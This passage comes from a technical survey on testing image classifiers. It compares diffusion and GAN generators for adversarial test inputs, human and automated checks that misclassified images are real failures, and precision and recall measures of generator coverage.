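$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log f(y' \mid x_{t-1})$$

Here $y'$ is the intended wrong label, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise at that step, and $s$ sets the strength of the push. The next denoising step starts from the altered image, which tends to turn the push into natural-looking detail.

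One difficulty is that $f$ learnt from clean images, so its gradients mean little while the image is still mostly noise. Several later methods therefore show the classifier an estimate of the finished image. They get it by solving the noising formula for $x_0$, with the network's prediction $\hat\epsilon$ in place of the true noise:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

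For laser scans, Bouras and colleagues start the attack after half the steps are done. Starting after a quarter of the steps reduced the target network's score by 53.6% rather than 46.8%, but the scans looked less like real ones. A norm-bounded attack reduced the score by 91.6% and produced slightly more realistic scans. The target network was already failing on generated scans before any attack, scoring only 9.2 out of 100, so these percentages are reductions from a very low score.

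An attacker can also use the classifier to change the starting noise. Dai and colleagues generate a complete image, compute the classifier's gradient with respect to the image's pixels, add a scaled copy of that gradient to $x_T$, and generate again. An attacker can instead leave the noise alone and adjust the condition, which for a text prompt is the list of numbers that encodes the words.

Dai and colleagues argue that GANs are unsuitable for this work. A GAN's generator trains only on ordinary random vectors, so a large change to a short latent vector may produce a distorted image, or one that really shows the wrong class. They expect many small changes to a much larger array of numbers to do less damage. This is plausible, but their method also changes the starting noise, so the diffusion model, too, receives an input unlike those it trained on. The difference is therefore one of degree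 and needs to be measured.

### The same search in both generators

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used the same gradient-free search method with GANs and a diffusion model. They started from 100 latent vectors per task and kept those whose images the classifier labelled correctly. For each of these, the search made 25 variants, selected the ten closest to causing an error, combined and randomly altered them, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds. The GANs were small class-conditional models for digits and CIFAR-10, and BigGAN for two ImageNet classes. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned for each task.

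Two of the study's 364 participants then labelled each misclassified image. The table shows how many of these images both participants recognised as the intended class, for small and large random changes to the latent vector.

| Task | GAN, small changes | GAN, large changes | Diffusion, small changes | Diffusion, large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 42 | 6 | 12 |
| House numbers | 5 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
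| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 29 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 23 | 23 | 39 | 46 |
| Pizza | 36 | 44 | 65 | 63 |

The GAN did much better on handwritten digits, perhaps because Stable Diffusion learnt mainly from colour pictures. On house numbers, each generator produced 15 useful images at its better setting. The diffusion model won clearly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. (Maryam and colleagues write that it kept up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their counts of 37 and 5 make it about seven times.)

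The pizza results support Dai and colleagues' prediction about labels. When the changes were large, people agreed that 86 of BigGAN's 99 misclassified images showed a recognisable object, but only 44 still showed pizza. For the diffusion model, all 73 misclassified images showed a recognisable object and 63 still showed pizza.

These results don't isolate the effect of the generator's design, because the GANs were trained only on the classifier's training images, while Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a far larger collection. This hardly matters to a tester, who can download Stable Diffusion already trained. A more serious problem is that Maryam and colleagues gave the prompt a weight of 3.5 when making the starting images but only 1.4 during the search. A lower weight lets the image depart further from the prompt, so some images may have changed class because of this setting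 rather than the search.

The GANs were much faster, taking between 0.7 and 21 milliseconds per image, while Stable Diffusion took one to two seconds. For pizza with large changes, the average BigGAN search ran for 48 rounds and would have spent about 25 seconds generating images. The diffusion search needed only 13 rounds, but those would have taken about ten minutes. If the searches that ended in something other than pizza are included, BigGAN took about one minute per useful image and Stable Diffusion about twelve.

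The ranking can reverse when people's time is counted. On CIFAR-10 with large changes, a person would have to check about 14 of the GAN's misclassified images to find one that kept its label, compared with two or three from the diffusion model. Setting up the generator can also be slow. BigGAN took 15 days to train on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion for the ImageNet tasks took 30 minutes.

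### Taking gradients through many steps

A gradient search through a GAN makes one backward pass through the generator for each update. Computing an exact gradient for a diffusion model's starting noise requires going back through every denoising step. This normally means storing the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried two ways around this in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. One applies the gradient from the finished image directly to the starting noise, without passing it back through the denoising steps. The other computes the full gradient but stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the rest. They made the images against one classifier, ResNet-50, and tested them on nine others. The average error rate was 75.3% with the shortcut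 and 88.0% with the full gradient. However, the shortcut version used 50 denoising steps and the full-gradient version used 10, so the gradients may not explain the whole difference.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, avoid storing the intermediate images altogether by making each step exactly reversible. They process two copies of the compressed image, $u$ and $v$, and update each one using the noise predicted from the other:

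$$u' = a_t u + b_t\,\hat\epsilon(v), \qquad v' = a_t v + b_t\,\hat\epsilon(u')$$

The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed for each step. Given $u'$ and $v'$, the program can compute $\hat\epsilon(u')$ and solve the second equation for $v$, then compute $\hat\epsilon(v)$ and solve the first for $u$. Another reversible step mixes the two copies. The backward pass can then reconstruct each earlier state as needed.

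This reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes, which would fit on the 24-gigabyte graphics card that Maryam and colleagues used. The average success rate barely changed, from 67.1% to 67.3%. Pan and colleagues also restricted the attack to the smooth, large-scale part of the compressed image. This made the changes less visible, reducing the perceptual distance LPIPS from 0.162 to 0.143, but lowered the success rate to 64.4%. With both modifications, LPIPS was 0.138 and the success rate was 65.0%.

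Pan and colleagues then used 1,000 photographs to make images against each of four classifiers in turn, and tested the images on ten other classifiers. IDATA's average success rate was only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points above the best rival's, so the memory saving is a better reason to use it than the extra errors it causes. For two of the four classifiers, though, the closest rival changed the images far more, with an LPIPS of about 0.38 compared with 0.13 for IDATA. The comparison did not include a GAN.

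### Staying close to a photograph

To start from a photograph, most of these methods run a deterministic version of the sampler backwards to find a starting noise that should reproduce the photograph. Small errors accumulate as they do this. The coupled updates in IDATA prevent these errors, but compressing and decompressing the photograph still loses some detail.

None of these studies measures reconstruction error for a GAN and a diffusion model on the same photographs, so it is unclear which reconstructs them better. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of extra weights on each photograph so that their diffusion model would reproduce it more reliably. The reconstructions had a structural similarity of 0.85 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The classifiers' average error rate rose only from 6.8% to 7.6%, so reconstruction by itself caused few extra mistakes, even though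 it changed the pictures.

The attack then has to cause errors without losing this resemblance. Dunn and colleagues found a similar conflict between realism and errors. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded both goals in a single objective, giving resemblance more weight lowered the success rate. They therefore fine-tune for resemblance first and attack afterwards, but some conflict remains. Changing the starting noise caused errors on 88.0% of images across the other nine classifiers, with a structural similarity of 0.69, while changing the encoded prompt caused errors on 62.1%, with a similarity of 0.82.

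This conflict matters much less to a tester with white-box access. On ResNet-50, whose gradients the attack used, changing the noise succeeded 99.7% of the time and changing the prompt 99.5%. Changing the prompt also reduced similarity barely more than reconstruction alone did. Testers examining their own classifier can therefore start with the prompt.

Automatic quality scores are not enough to tell whether an attack has changed an image too much. One score meant to predict how attractive people find a picture averaged 4.99 for the original photographs and 5.39 after the attack on the starting noise. The diffusion model had apparently made the pictures more attractive, but the higher score doesn't show that they still depicted the same thing.

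### Starting from an instruction

A tester who has no suitable photograph can describe the image in words. The method in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from instructions such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe". During denoising, it takes up to four large steps to preview the finished image. It then adjusts the current noisy image so that the classifier does worse on the preview, and takes an ordinary small step. A limit keeps the result close to the image the same run would have produced without the attack.

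The preview helps because the classifier responds to something close to the final picture. With gradients from one classifier, ViT-B, the average success rate across six classifiers rose from 43.3% with no preview to 60.1% with the longest preview. The time per image rose from 4.5 to 7.9 seconds.

Hu and colleagues also use two sensible rules for counting success. The classifier must label the unattacked version correctly, which excludes errors that the generator would have caused anyway. In their harder test, the wrong label must also fall outside the broad category in the instruction, so mistaking a great white shark for a tiger shark, for example, doesn't count.

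With the change held to one fixed limit, their method succeeded on 62.0% to 75.8% of images in the ordinary test and 47.9% to 57.4% in the harder one, depending on which classifier supplied the gradients. It beat the other attacks in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, an ordinary pixel attack succeeded 63.7% of the time, compared with 57.4% for their method, but with about four times the perceptual distance. Hu and colleagues report that their method beat that attack too when they allowed larger changes.

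They did not report asking people to label the images. As evidence that each attacked image kept its label, they point to its similarity to an unattacked image that the classifier got right. This is reasonable for small changes, but relying on similarity also keeps the search near what the diffusion model would normally produce from the instruction.

The instruction sets the subject of the picture but not the cause of the error. Hu and colleagues noticed from the results that the attack had added fog to a castle and changed the lighting on a jellyfish. A tester could ask for "a woman with glasses" and "a woman without glasses" from the same starting noise, but this method would not ensure that the rest of the face stayed the same.

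The same approach can generate three-dimensional objects, but those results are much weaker. ResNet-50 recognised only 21.5% of the objects without the attack and 2.8% with it, so most of the errors were not caused by the attack.

### Using only the classifier's scores

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on classifiers that return label probabilities but no gradients. The attack runs the last five denoising steps in reverse to turn a photograph into a noisy compressed image, then denoises it again. Before the first denoising step and after each one, it tries random changes to the compressed image and estimates a gradient from how the probabilities change.

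With at most 720 queries per photograph, Chen and colleagues' attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%. The stronger of Jiang and colleagues' attacks, which relied on errors transferring from other classifiers, left accuracy at 17.7%. Chen and colleagues' images were also more like ordinary photographs as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of two collections of images and is lower when they are more alike. FID was 57.8 for the unaltered photographs, 59.6 for Chen and colleagues' attack, and 72.0 for Jiang and colleagues'.

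Chen and colleagues also used the condition to steer each step towards the classifier's second choice of label. Accuracy fell to 6.1%, but FID rose to 67.4. Some of the extra errors may not be errors, because steering a picture of a cat towards "dog" can add real features of a dog. They acknowledge that this guidance can change what the image shows, and they report no human labels.

Searching for a small change to the encoded prompt harmed the images less. Adding this prompt search to an image search with half the query budget reduced accuracy from 21.3% to 15.4%. Using a similar number of extra queries on the image instead worked better, reducing accuracy to 12.1%. The prompt search alone left ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 67.9%, whereas Jiang and colleagues achieved near-total success by changing the prompt using full gradients.

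For comparison, they ran the search from Latent-HSJA, which uses only the classifier's top label, inside the diffusion model. It left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. The extra queries moved the images closer to the originals and to the decision boundary, and many returned to the correct class once the researchers saved them as 8-bit files. Testers should therefore run the classifier again on the saved image. Both searches used a diffusion model, so the results can't be used to compare diffusion models with GANs.

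### When a GAN is still the better choice

In the direct comparison, a GAN did better than a diffusion model on handwritten digits, and it may also do better on other simple images unlike those the diffusion model was trained on. A GAN also makes sense when the tester needs a very large number of images, has little graphics memory, or repeats the search every time the classifier changes. It saves the most time if a suitable GAN already exists and people can reject its bad images quickly.

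GANs have better-developed tools for testing a named attribute. A tester can add glasses with an attribute-conditioned generator or a StyleGAN edit described in text, then measure what else changed. The diffusion attacks described here search for any change that causes an error, and none of these studies measures how well a diffusion model changes one attribute while preserving the others. A GAN trained on faces is therefore the better starting point for testing whether glasses confuse the female/male classifier, although Maryam and colleagues did not include faces in their comparison.

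For headscarves, a diffusion model's wider range of images is worth the extra time. Before attacking the classifier, the tester should run it on a few dozen generated images of women in headscarves. If it already gets most of them wrong, as ResNet-50 did with the three-dimensional objects, the tester has to find out whether the headscarves or the generator caused the errors, which an attack would make harder.

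## Checking that a misclassified image is a real failure

Suppose a search edits generated faces that are meant to show women and returns 1,000 that the classifier labels male. Some may be too distorted for anyone to label. Others may show a person whom most people would call a man, in which case the classifier is right. Others may be clear pictures of women that the classifier already got wrong before the edit, because the generator blurs hair or smooths skin. Those are errors, but the edit did not cause them, and a camera might never produce such a picture.

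*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's list. A photograph of a car is realistic, but it is not a valid input for an animal classifier. A crudely altered picture of a dog may look absurd and still be valid, because people can still see that it shows an animal. Label preservation is a separate condition. One tool in the study started from a house number 5 and produced a convincing house number that people read as 1. That image is valid, but a classifier that no longer answers "5" has not made a mistake.

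### A study of five test generators

Riccio and Tonella compared five tools that search for inputs a classifier gets wrong. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of an existing image. DeepXplore adds patches or changes the brightness, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. DeepJanus turns a digit into a vector drawing, moves the control points and redraws it. The other two use generative models. Sinvad adds a random number to one entry of a latent vector, and Feature Perturbations, a later tool from Dunn and colleagues, alters the output of a generator's first layers.

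Each tool produced 100 misclassified images of a handwritten 5 and 100 of a 5 on a house. All the tools except DeepJanus, which could not draw pizza, also produced 20 of pizza. Two of the study's 220 Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image and could answer that it showed no digit or no real object. The table leaves out images on which the two workers disagreed about validity or the label.

| Tool | Handwritten: valid | of those, label kept | House numbers: valid | of those, label kept | Pizza: valid | of those, label kept |
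|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

On house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average, and for two tools the figure was 9%. Some of these losses may be due to people misreading the images. DLFuzz adds noise too faint to turn one digit into another, yet people judged that half of its valid house numbers had lost their label. The photographs are small and blurred and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread many of the originals too. Riccio and Tonella don't report how well people read the unaltered photographs, so their results can't separate misreadings from real changes of label.

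They suggest that Sinvad did badly on house numbers and pizza because it lets the values inside the generator go beyond the range seen in training, while Feature Perturbations keeps them within it. More generally, they attribute invalid images from generative models to gaps in the latent space, where a vector between two good images does not give a good image. The pizza results support the first explanation, because both tools used BigGAN. The workers agreed about only ten of Sinvad's 20 images and judged six of those valid, while all 20 from Feature Perturbations were recognisable pizzas. Keeping a generator within its normal range makes it draw a proper digit, but the digit may still be the wrong one. On handwritten digits, nearly half the images from each tool no longer matched their labels.

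### Correcting a count of failures

A tester can use these rates to correct a reported number of failures. For Feature Perturbations on house numbers, 81% of the misclassified images were valid and 46% of the valid ones kept their label. Out of 1,000 misclassified images, that gives

$$1{,}000 \times 0.81 \times 0.46 \approx 373$$

About 190 images show no readable house number, and another 437 show a different digit from the one the tool assumed.

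Even 373 is a generous estimate, because the 81% leaves out images on which the two workers disagreed. They agreed on 75 of the 100 images and judged 61 of those valid, and about 28 of the 61 kept their label. If an image counts only when both workers read it as a 5, about 280 of the 1,000 reported failures are real. Because the sample has only 100 images, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 200 to 375.

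### Using an autoencoder as a validator

Labelling thousands of images by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the check. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image into a mean and a variance for each latent number, where an ordinary autoencoder gives a single vector. The check works as follows:

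1. Train the VAE on the same images as the classifier.
2. Encode the image under test, $x$, and draw a latent vector from the resulting distribution.
3. Decode that vector into a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel, written $\mu_{\hat x}$ and $\sigma_{\hat x}$.
4. Compute the reconstruction probability $p(x \mid \mu_{\hat x}, \sigma_{\hat x})$, and reject the image if it falls below a threshold.

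The VAE has learnt to rebuild images like those it trained on, so a low probability suggests that $x$ is unlike them. To set the threshold, Dola and colleagues add a second collection of images that should be rejected, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier. They choose the threshold with the highest F-measure, which balances wrongly accepted images against wrongly rejected ones. The F-measure for handwritten digits was 0.99, but telling a digit from a shirt is much easier than telling a legible digit from an illegible one.

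Riccio and Tonella tested this validator and another called SelfOracle, which also uses a VAE but needs no second collection. SelfOracle fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training images and rejects any image whose error is beyond a chosen point on that curve. Averaged over the three tasks, the two validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but people judged about 88% of the images valid by the same averaging, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often.

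The validators do worse on images from generative models. Both accepted all 26 images from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations that people judged invalid. A VAE checks whether an image has the same low-level detail as the training data, and a generator trained on that data reproduces the detail even when the image as a whole makes no sense. Neither validator checks the label, so a clear image of a 1 passes even if its label is 5.

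Validators also reject valid images. DeepJanus generated its house numbers in black and white, whereas the training set contained colour photographs. People could read 46 of the generated images, but both validators rejected all 46. If someone generates images of women in headscarves because the training data contains so few, a validator could reject those images too.

The result also depends on which model checks the images. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, a network that predicts an image pixel by pixel, it rejected every handwritten digit that DLFuzz had made. For one of the four classifiers, the VAE had rejected fewer than 1% of them. In Riccio and Tonella's study, whenever people agreed about whether a DLFuzz digit was valid, they judged it valid.

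### How invalid inputs inflate neuron coverage

Some testers judge a set of inputs by its neuron coverage, the share of the classifier's neurons that at least one input activates above a threshold. Neuron coverage doesn't measure the variety of inputs that a generator can reach. In ordinary software, invalid inputs mostly run error-handling code, so they add little to the coverage of the rest of the program. A classifier has no separate part for handling errors, so an invalid image passes through the same neurons as a valid one and can also raise the coverage.

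Dola and colleagues show how invalid images can raise a test score, using a digit classifier with 52 neurons. A hundred valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 of the neurons, a score of 0.692. Adding a hundred invalid images raised this to 42 neurons, or 0.808, although the tester had learnt nothing more about how the classifier handles digits. Across eight classifiers, three tools and four such measures, the invalid images scored at least as high as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. A third of those comparisons involve DeepConcolic, but the VAE rejected all of that tool's images, so there were no valid ones to compare them with. Without DeepConcolic, the share is a little under 60%.

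They also report that, on average, 42% of the images from the three tools were invalid, meaning that the VAE rejected them. The true share is probably lower, because VAEs reject many digits that people can read. To generate fewer invalid images, they added the reconstruction probability to DeepXplore's objective. This produced 5.6 times as many valid handwritten digits, but that figure also needs caution because the same VAE guided the search and judged the results.

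### Checks to run before asking people

The easiest check, which Na and colleagues made, is to run the classifier on the unedited image first. Maryam and colleagues tested GANs, a diffusion model and a VAE as generators. The VAE started from real test photographs, so its unedited outputs were reconstructions. The classifier recognised 99 of 100 reconstructed handwritten digits but only 25 of 100 pizzas and 14 of 100 teddy bears. A tester who skipped this check could have reported the other 86 teddy bears as failures, even though the classifier got them wrong before any edit. The classifier also gets some real photographs wrong, so the tester should run it on the original photograph too, and attribute a failure to the edit only if the classifier gets both the photograph and the unedited reconstruction right.

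An image can pass the check even if the classifier was already close to getting it wrong before the edit. At the larger step size, the search needed an average of 1.4 rounds to make the classifier fail on the 14 remaining reconstructed teddy bears, compared with 26 for the GAN's teddy bears, so the reconstructions were probably close to failing already. Also recording the gap between the correct label's score and the next-highest score before the edit would reveal such cases.

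People may also need to see the starting image. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, show a generated digit that the classifier labelled as intended but people did not accept as an example of its class. If a search starts from such an image, a small edit only produces another unreadable image. This makes some common automatic measures of validity less reliable, including similarity to the starting image and pixel distance, both listed in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). Merabishvili and colleagues required a structural similarity of at least 0.95 between the images before and after the search, but people accepted only 11 of the 25 resulting digits at the generator's normal setting.

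The next check is to compare the edit with random edits of the same size. Suppose that adding glasses makes the classifier wrong on 30 of 100 faces that it had labelled correctly. If random edits cause 25 errors, most of the 30 may come from changing the image in any way. If they cause only two, the glasses are a much better explanation. A latent step of a given length may transform the face in one direction and hardly affect it in another, so the tester should also match the visible change, for example with the perceptual distance LPIPS. People also need to label the randomly edited faces, as they do the faces with added glasses, because random edits can change a face's apparent gender too.

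### What the human studies measure

Several people should label the remaining faces without knowing which label the generator was supposed to produce. They need a "none of these" option so that they don't have to guess when an image is too smeared to label. The tester should mix in reconstructions and real photographs to find out how often people disagree with the assumed label on unedited faces.

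Song and colleagues had workers label real handwritten digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known label. So the generated digits that failed their human check mostly failed because of the images, not careless workers. The researchers chose digits and faces partly because workers find collections such as CIFAR-10 more ambiguous. Testing workers on real images matters more for those harder tasks.

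Validity percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Riccio and Tonella leave disagreements out of the total, while Maryam and colleagues count them as invalid. The same 100 images of house numbers from Feature Perturbations are 81% valid by the first rule and 61% by the second.

The number of people who label each image also affects the result. If each person independently gives an image its intended label with probability 0.8, a majority of five will do so 94% of the time, but two people will both do so only 64% of the time. Song and colleagues' majority of five would therefore give a higher figure than requiring two people to agree, even on the same images.

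Merabishvili and colleagues instead told two assessors the intended class and asked whether the image was a valid example of it. The assessors discussed any disagreement until they reached a consensus. Their answer covers both validity and label preservation. Naming the class also prompts the assessors, since someone who would otherwise call an ambiguous stroke a 1 may accept it as a 7 when asked whether it is a 7.

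Asking people to pick the generated image out of a pair measures how realistic it looks but doesn't show whether its intended label is correct. In such a test, people identified about three-quarters of Song and colleagues' digits as fake, though they assigned the intended label to most digits made in the same way. A tester needs people's labels to know whether the classifier was wrong, and also needs the realism test when studying an attacker who has to escape notice.

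### Validity in newer GANs and diffusion models

Maryam and colleagues asked people about both conditions, so their results show how differently the two can behave. For the larger changes to the latent vector, the shares were:

| Task | GAN: valid | of those, label kept | Diffusion: valid | of those, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 70% | 63% | 40% | 34% |
| House numbers | 36% | 50% | 23% | 18% |
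| CIFAR-10 | 32% | 23% | 62% | 69% |
| Teddy bears | 84% | 32% | 94% | 56% |
| Pizza | 87% | 51% | 100% | 86% |

A validity score alone can mislead, since only a third of BigGAN's valid images for the teddy bear class still showed a teddy bear. The ImageNet scores also appear to use a looser standard, because people could answer "another real-world object", which seems to have counted as valid even though it isn't a label from the classifier's list.

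A GAN user can often make images more acceptable through truncation, which moves each latent vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical images. Using StyleGAN2, Merabishvili and colleagues found that when they lowered $\psi$ from 1 to 0.6, people accepted 80% of the handwritten digits, up from 44%, and 68% of the CIFAR-10 images, up from 52%. Each percentage comes from 25 images, so the CIFAR-10 gain is four images and could easily be chance.

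The accepted digits also became more alike, as the average LPIPS distance between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Truncating only as much as each starting vector needed gave 15 accepted digits from 161 vectors, compared with 11 from 504 without truncation, and these 15 digits were more varied. This adaptive method did not help on CIFAR-10. Truncation is also a poor choice for testing on unusual faces, because it moves every face towards the average.

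### Vision-language models as judges

Unlike a VAE, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, can judge which label an image should have. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) use one in Detect, a method described in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*. Detect changes one StyleGAN style channel at a time and measures the effect on the classifier's score. For each influential change, the vision-language model is given the original face, the edited face and a map of their differences, and judges whether the change concerns the attribute under test, such as glasses. If it does, Detect continues the search until the classifier's answer changes, and the vision-language model labels the resulting image.

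Chen, Weissl and Stocco compared seven models with 69 crowd workers at labelling images near the decision boundary and at deciding what an edit had changed. All but one of the models came close to the level at which people agree with each other on labels. Deciding what an edit had changed was harder. The models were from 2025, and current ones may well do better. The researchers warn that general-purpose models are unreliable when a task needs expert knowledge, as with medical images or closely related species, and they skipped the relevance judgement for dog breeds.

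Detect uses the model's labels only for edits that the model classifies as relevant, and restores the original label for the rest. Those remaining edits count as evidence of a bad classifier, so mistakes in judging relevance, the harder task, directly affect the results. For one glasses classifier, Detect found that 113 of 168 influential edits had nothing to do with glasses, compared with 86 of 415 for another. This comparison is only as reliable as the model's relevance judgements. With the female/male classifier, a judge might call an eyebrow edit irrelevant even though it made the face look more masculine.

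Evidence from neighbouring tasks is encouraging about how well recent models read pictures. *VRIQ* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and human annotators agreed on 92.8% of 1,045 judgements about whether a description correctly identified what a visual puzzle showed. Cohen's kappa was 0.86. It corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

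Kappa is much more informative than raw agreement when most images are valid. In Riccio and Tonella's study, SelfOracle accepted every image from the two generative tools as valid, so it agreed with people 93% of the time but had a kappa of zero.

A model's answers can be unstable even when its overall agreement with people is high. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to label sentences and told them to ignore any accompanying picture. The pictures still changed individual labels, although overall agreement with people stayed the same. Among the labels that differed between two opposing pictures, only 37% shifted towards the meaning shown. That task did not involve judging images, but the result is a reason to ask the model about each edited face both alone and beside its original, and to have a person check the face if the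 answers differ.

A tester could have a model label all 1,000 faces and people label a random 200 of them, then calculate kappa on those 200. The 200 should include faces that the model rejected, or the tester won't find the model's wrong rejections. The tester should also compare the labels separately for each edit, because a model that labels most faces correctly but often labels older women as men would miss the classifier errors that ageing causes.

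## Comparing methods by realism, coverage and the failures they find

After people confirm that a batch of misclassified faces are real failures, the tester knows some of the classifier's errors but not how many other kinds remain. That number depends on which kinds the method could find.

### The limits of a method's reach

Let $\mathcal{A}_u$ again be the set of realistic images that the classifier gets wrong. (Dunn and colleagues use a larger set, which includes unrealistic images that people can still recognise.) The real failures that a method $m$ can find all lie in

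$$\mathcal{A}_u \cap R_m \cap S_m \cap K_m$$

$R_m$ is the generator's range, the set of images it can produce. $S_m$ contains the images that the search can reach with the time and queries available. $K_m$ contains the images whose true label matches the one the method assumes. If the tester requests a 3 but the generator produces an 8, the method counts a correct prediction of 8 as an error and misses the real error if the classifier predicts 3.

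A norm bound limits the range to the neighbourhood of the test photographs, and a fixed attribute list limits it to the edits that annotators labelled. Keeping the latent vector near its starting point, or editing one attribute at a time, leaves the range unchanged but reduces how much of it is searched. Checks on the label can also exclude failures. Song and colleagues' optional check keeps only images that an extra classifier assigns to the requested class, so it discards images that fool both classifiers. Na and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues, leave out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Excluding these images is a fair way to measure an attack, but it hides any fault that affects every image of some kind.

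Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, use an objective that contains all three limits. They split StyleGAN's latent numbers into a coarse part $z_\parallel$, which may affect the label, and a fine part $z_\perp$, which they assume does not. The classifier's worst-case loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde z_\perp \in \mathcal{Z}_\perp} L\big(f(G(z_\parallel, \tilde z_\perp)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

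The generator $G$ determines the range of inputs, and the label $y$ comes from the assumption about $z_\perp$. The maximum is defined over every permitted fine setting in $\mathcal{Z}_\perp$, but the search starts from five random settings and changes each number by at most 0.03, so it can miss a worse setting elsewhere.

A success rate applies only within these limits. Suppose two classifiers agree on every image a generator can produce, but one of them also mislabels every woman in a face mask, which the generator can't draw. A search that starts from the same random numbers will return the same images and the same success rate for both. Even an exact error rate inside the generator's range would leave the overall error rate uncertain. If the range covers 90% of the photographs the classifier will be given, and the classifier gets 1% of those wrong, its overall error rate could be anything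 from 0.9% to 10.9%.

### Why generators leave things out

The GAN objective gives a generator little reason to include rare cases. Suppose that a generator matches its training data perfectly, except that it omits one kind of picture, which makes up a share $q$ of the data, and produces everything else slightly more often. With the best possible discriminator, the value of the objective for small $q$ is about

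$$-\log 4 + q\log 2$$

A perfect generator would have a loss of $-\log 4$, or about −1.39. If one training photograph in 1,000 shows a headscarf, leaving out headscarves raises the loss by only 0.0007. The generator also learns only from the discriminator's response to images it has produced, so a batch without headscarves gives it no direct information about how to draw one.

Researchers call this problem mode dropping or mode collapse. A mode is a cluster of similar images, such as faces in hats. Usage varies, and *CADMA* (2026) uses "mode collapse" for producing too many images of one kind and "mode dropping" for producing too few of a kind that the generator does include. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) found evidence for the common belief that variational autoencoders are less prone to mode collapse than GANs but produce worse images.

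### Measuring fidelity and coverage separately

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, compare a set of real images with an equal number of generated ones. A trained classifier turns each image into a feature vector. Around every vector they draw a ball that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set, usually the third. The balls together, written $B(\Phi)$ for a set $\Phi$, approximate the region that the set occupies. With $\Phi_r$ for the real images and $\Phi_g$ for the generated ones,

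$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\Phi_g \cap B(\Phi_r)|}{|\Phi_g|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\Phi_r \cap B(\Phi_g)|}{|\Phi_r|}$$

Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator could roughly reproduce. A generator that drops some modes but reproduces the rest well has high precision and low recall. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) calls the opposite case, full recall with partial precision, mode invention.

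Truncation increases realism but reduces coverage. With strong truncation, StyleGAN produced good faces with similar poses, colours and backgrounds. Weaker truncation added variety, such as hats and sunglasses, but distorted some of the faces. A tester looking for errors caused by hats may therefore have to accept worse pictures on average.

FID combines realism and coverage in one number, so a good score can hide missing variety. BigGAN had very low recall for lemons and broccoli, although its FID for both was good. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) found that 10,000 real photographs, less than 1% of ImageNet's training set, had an FID of 4.13, which would count as very good for a generator.

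Recall also has problems. When Vashist and colleagues compared real ImageNet photographs with other real ones, recall was 0.52 with 10,000 photographs and 0.50 with 50,000, so even a perfect generator would score only about 0.5 at their settings. The reason may be that each ball reaches only to the nearest neighbour, so the balls shrink as the set gets denser. Vashist and colleagues instead attribute the result to balls that are too large, but this is less likely because 0.5 is well below the maximum score of 1.

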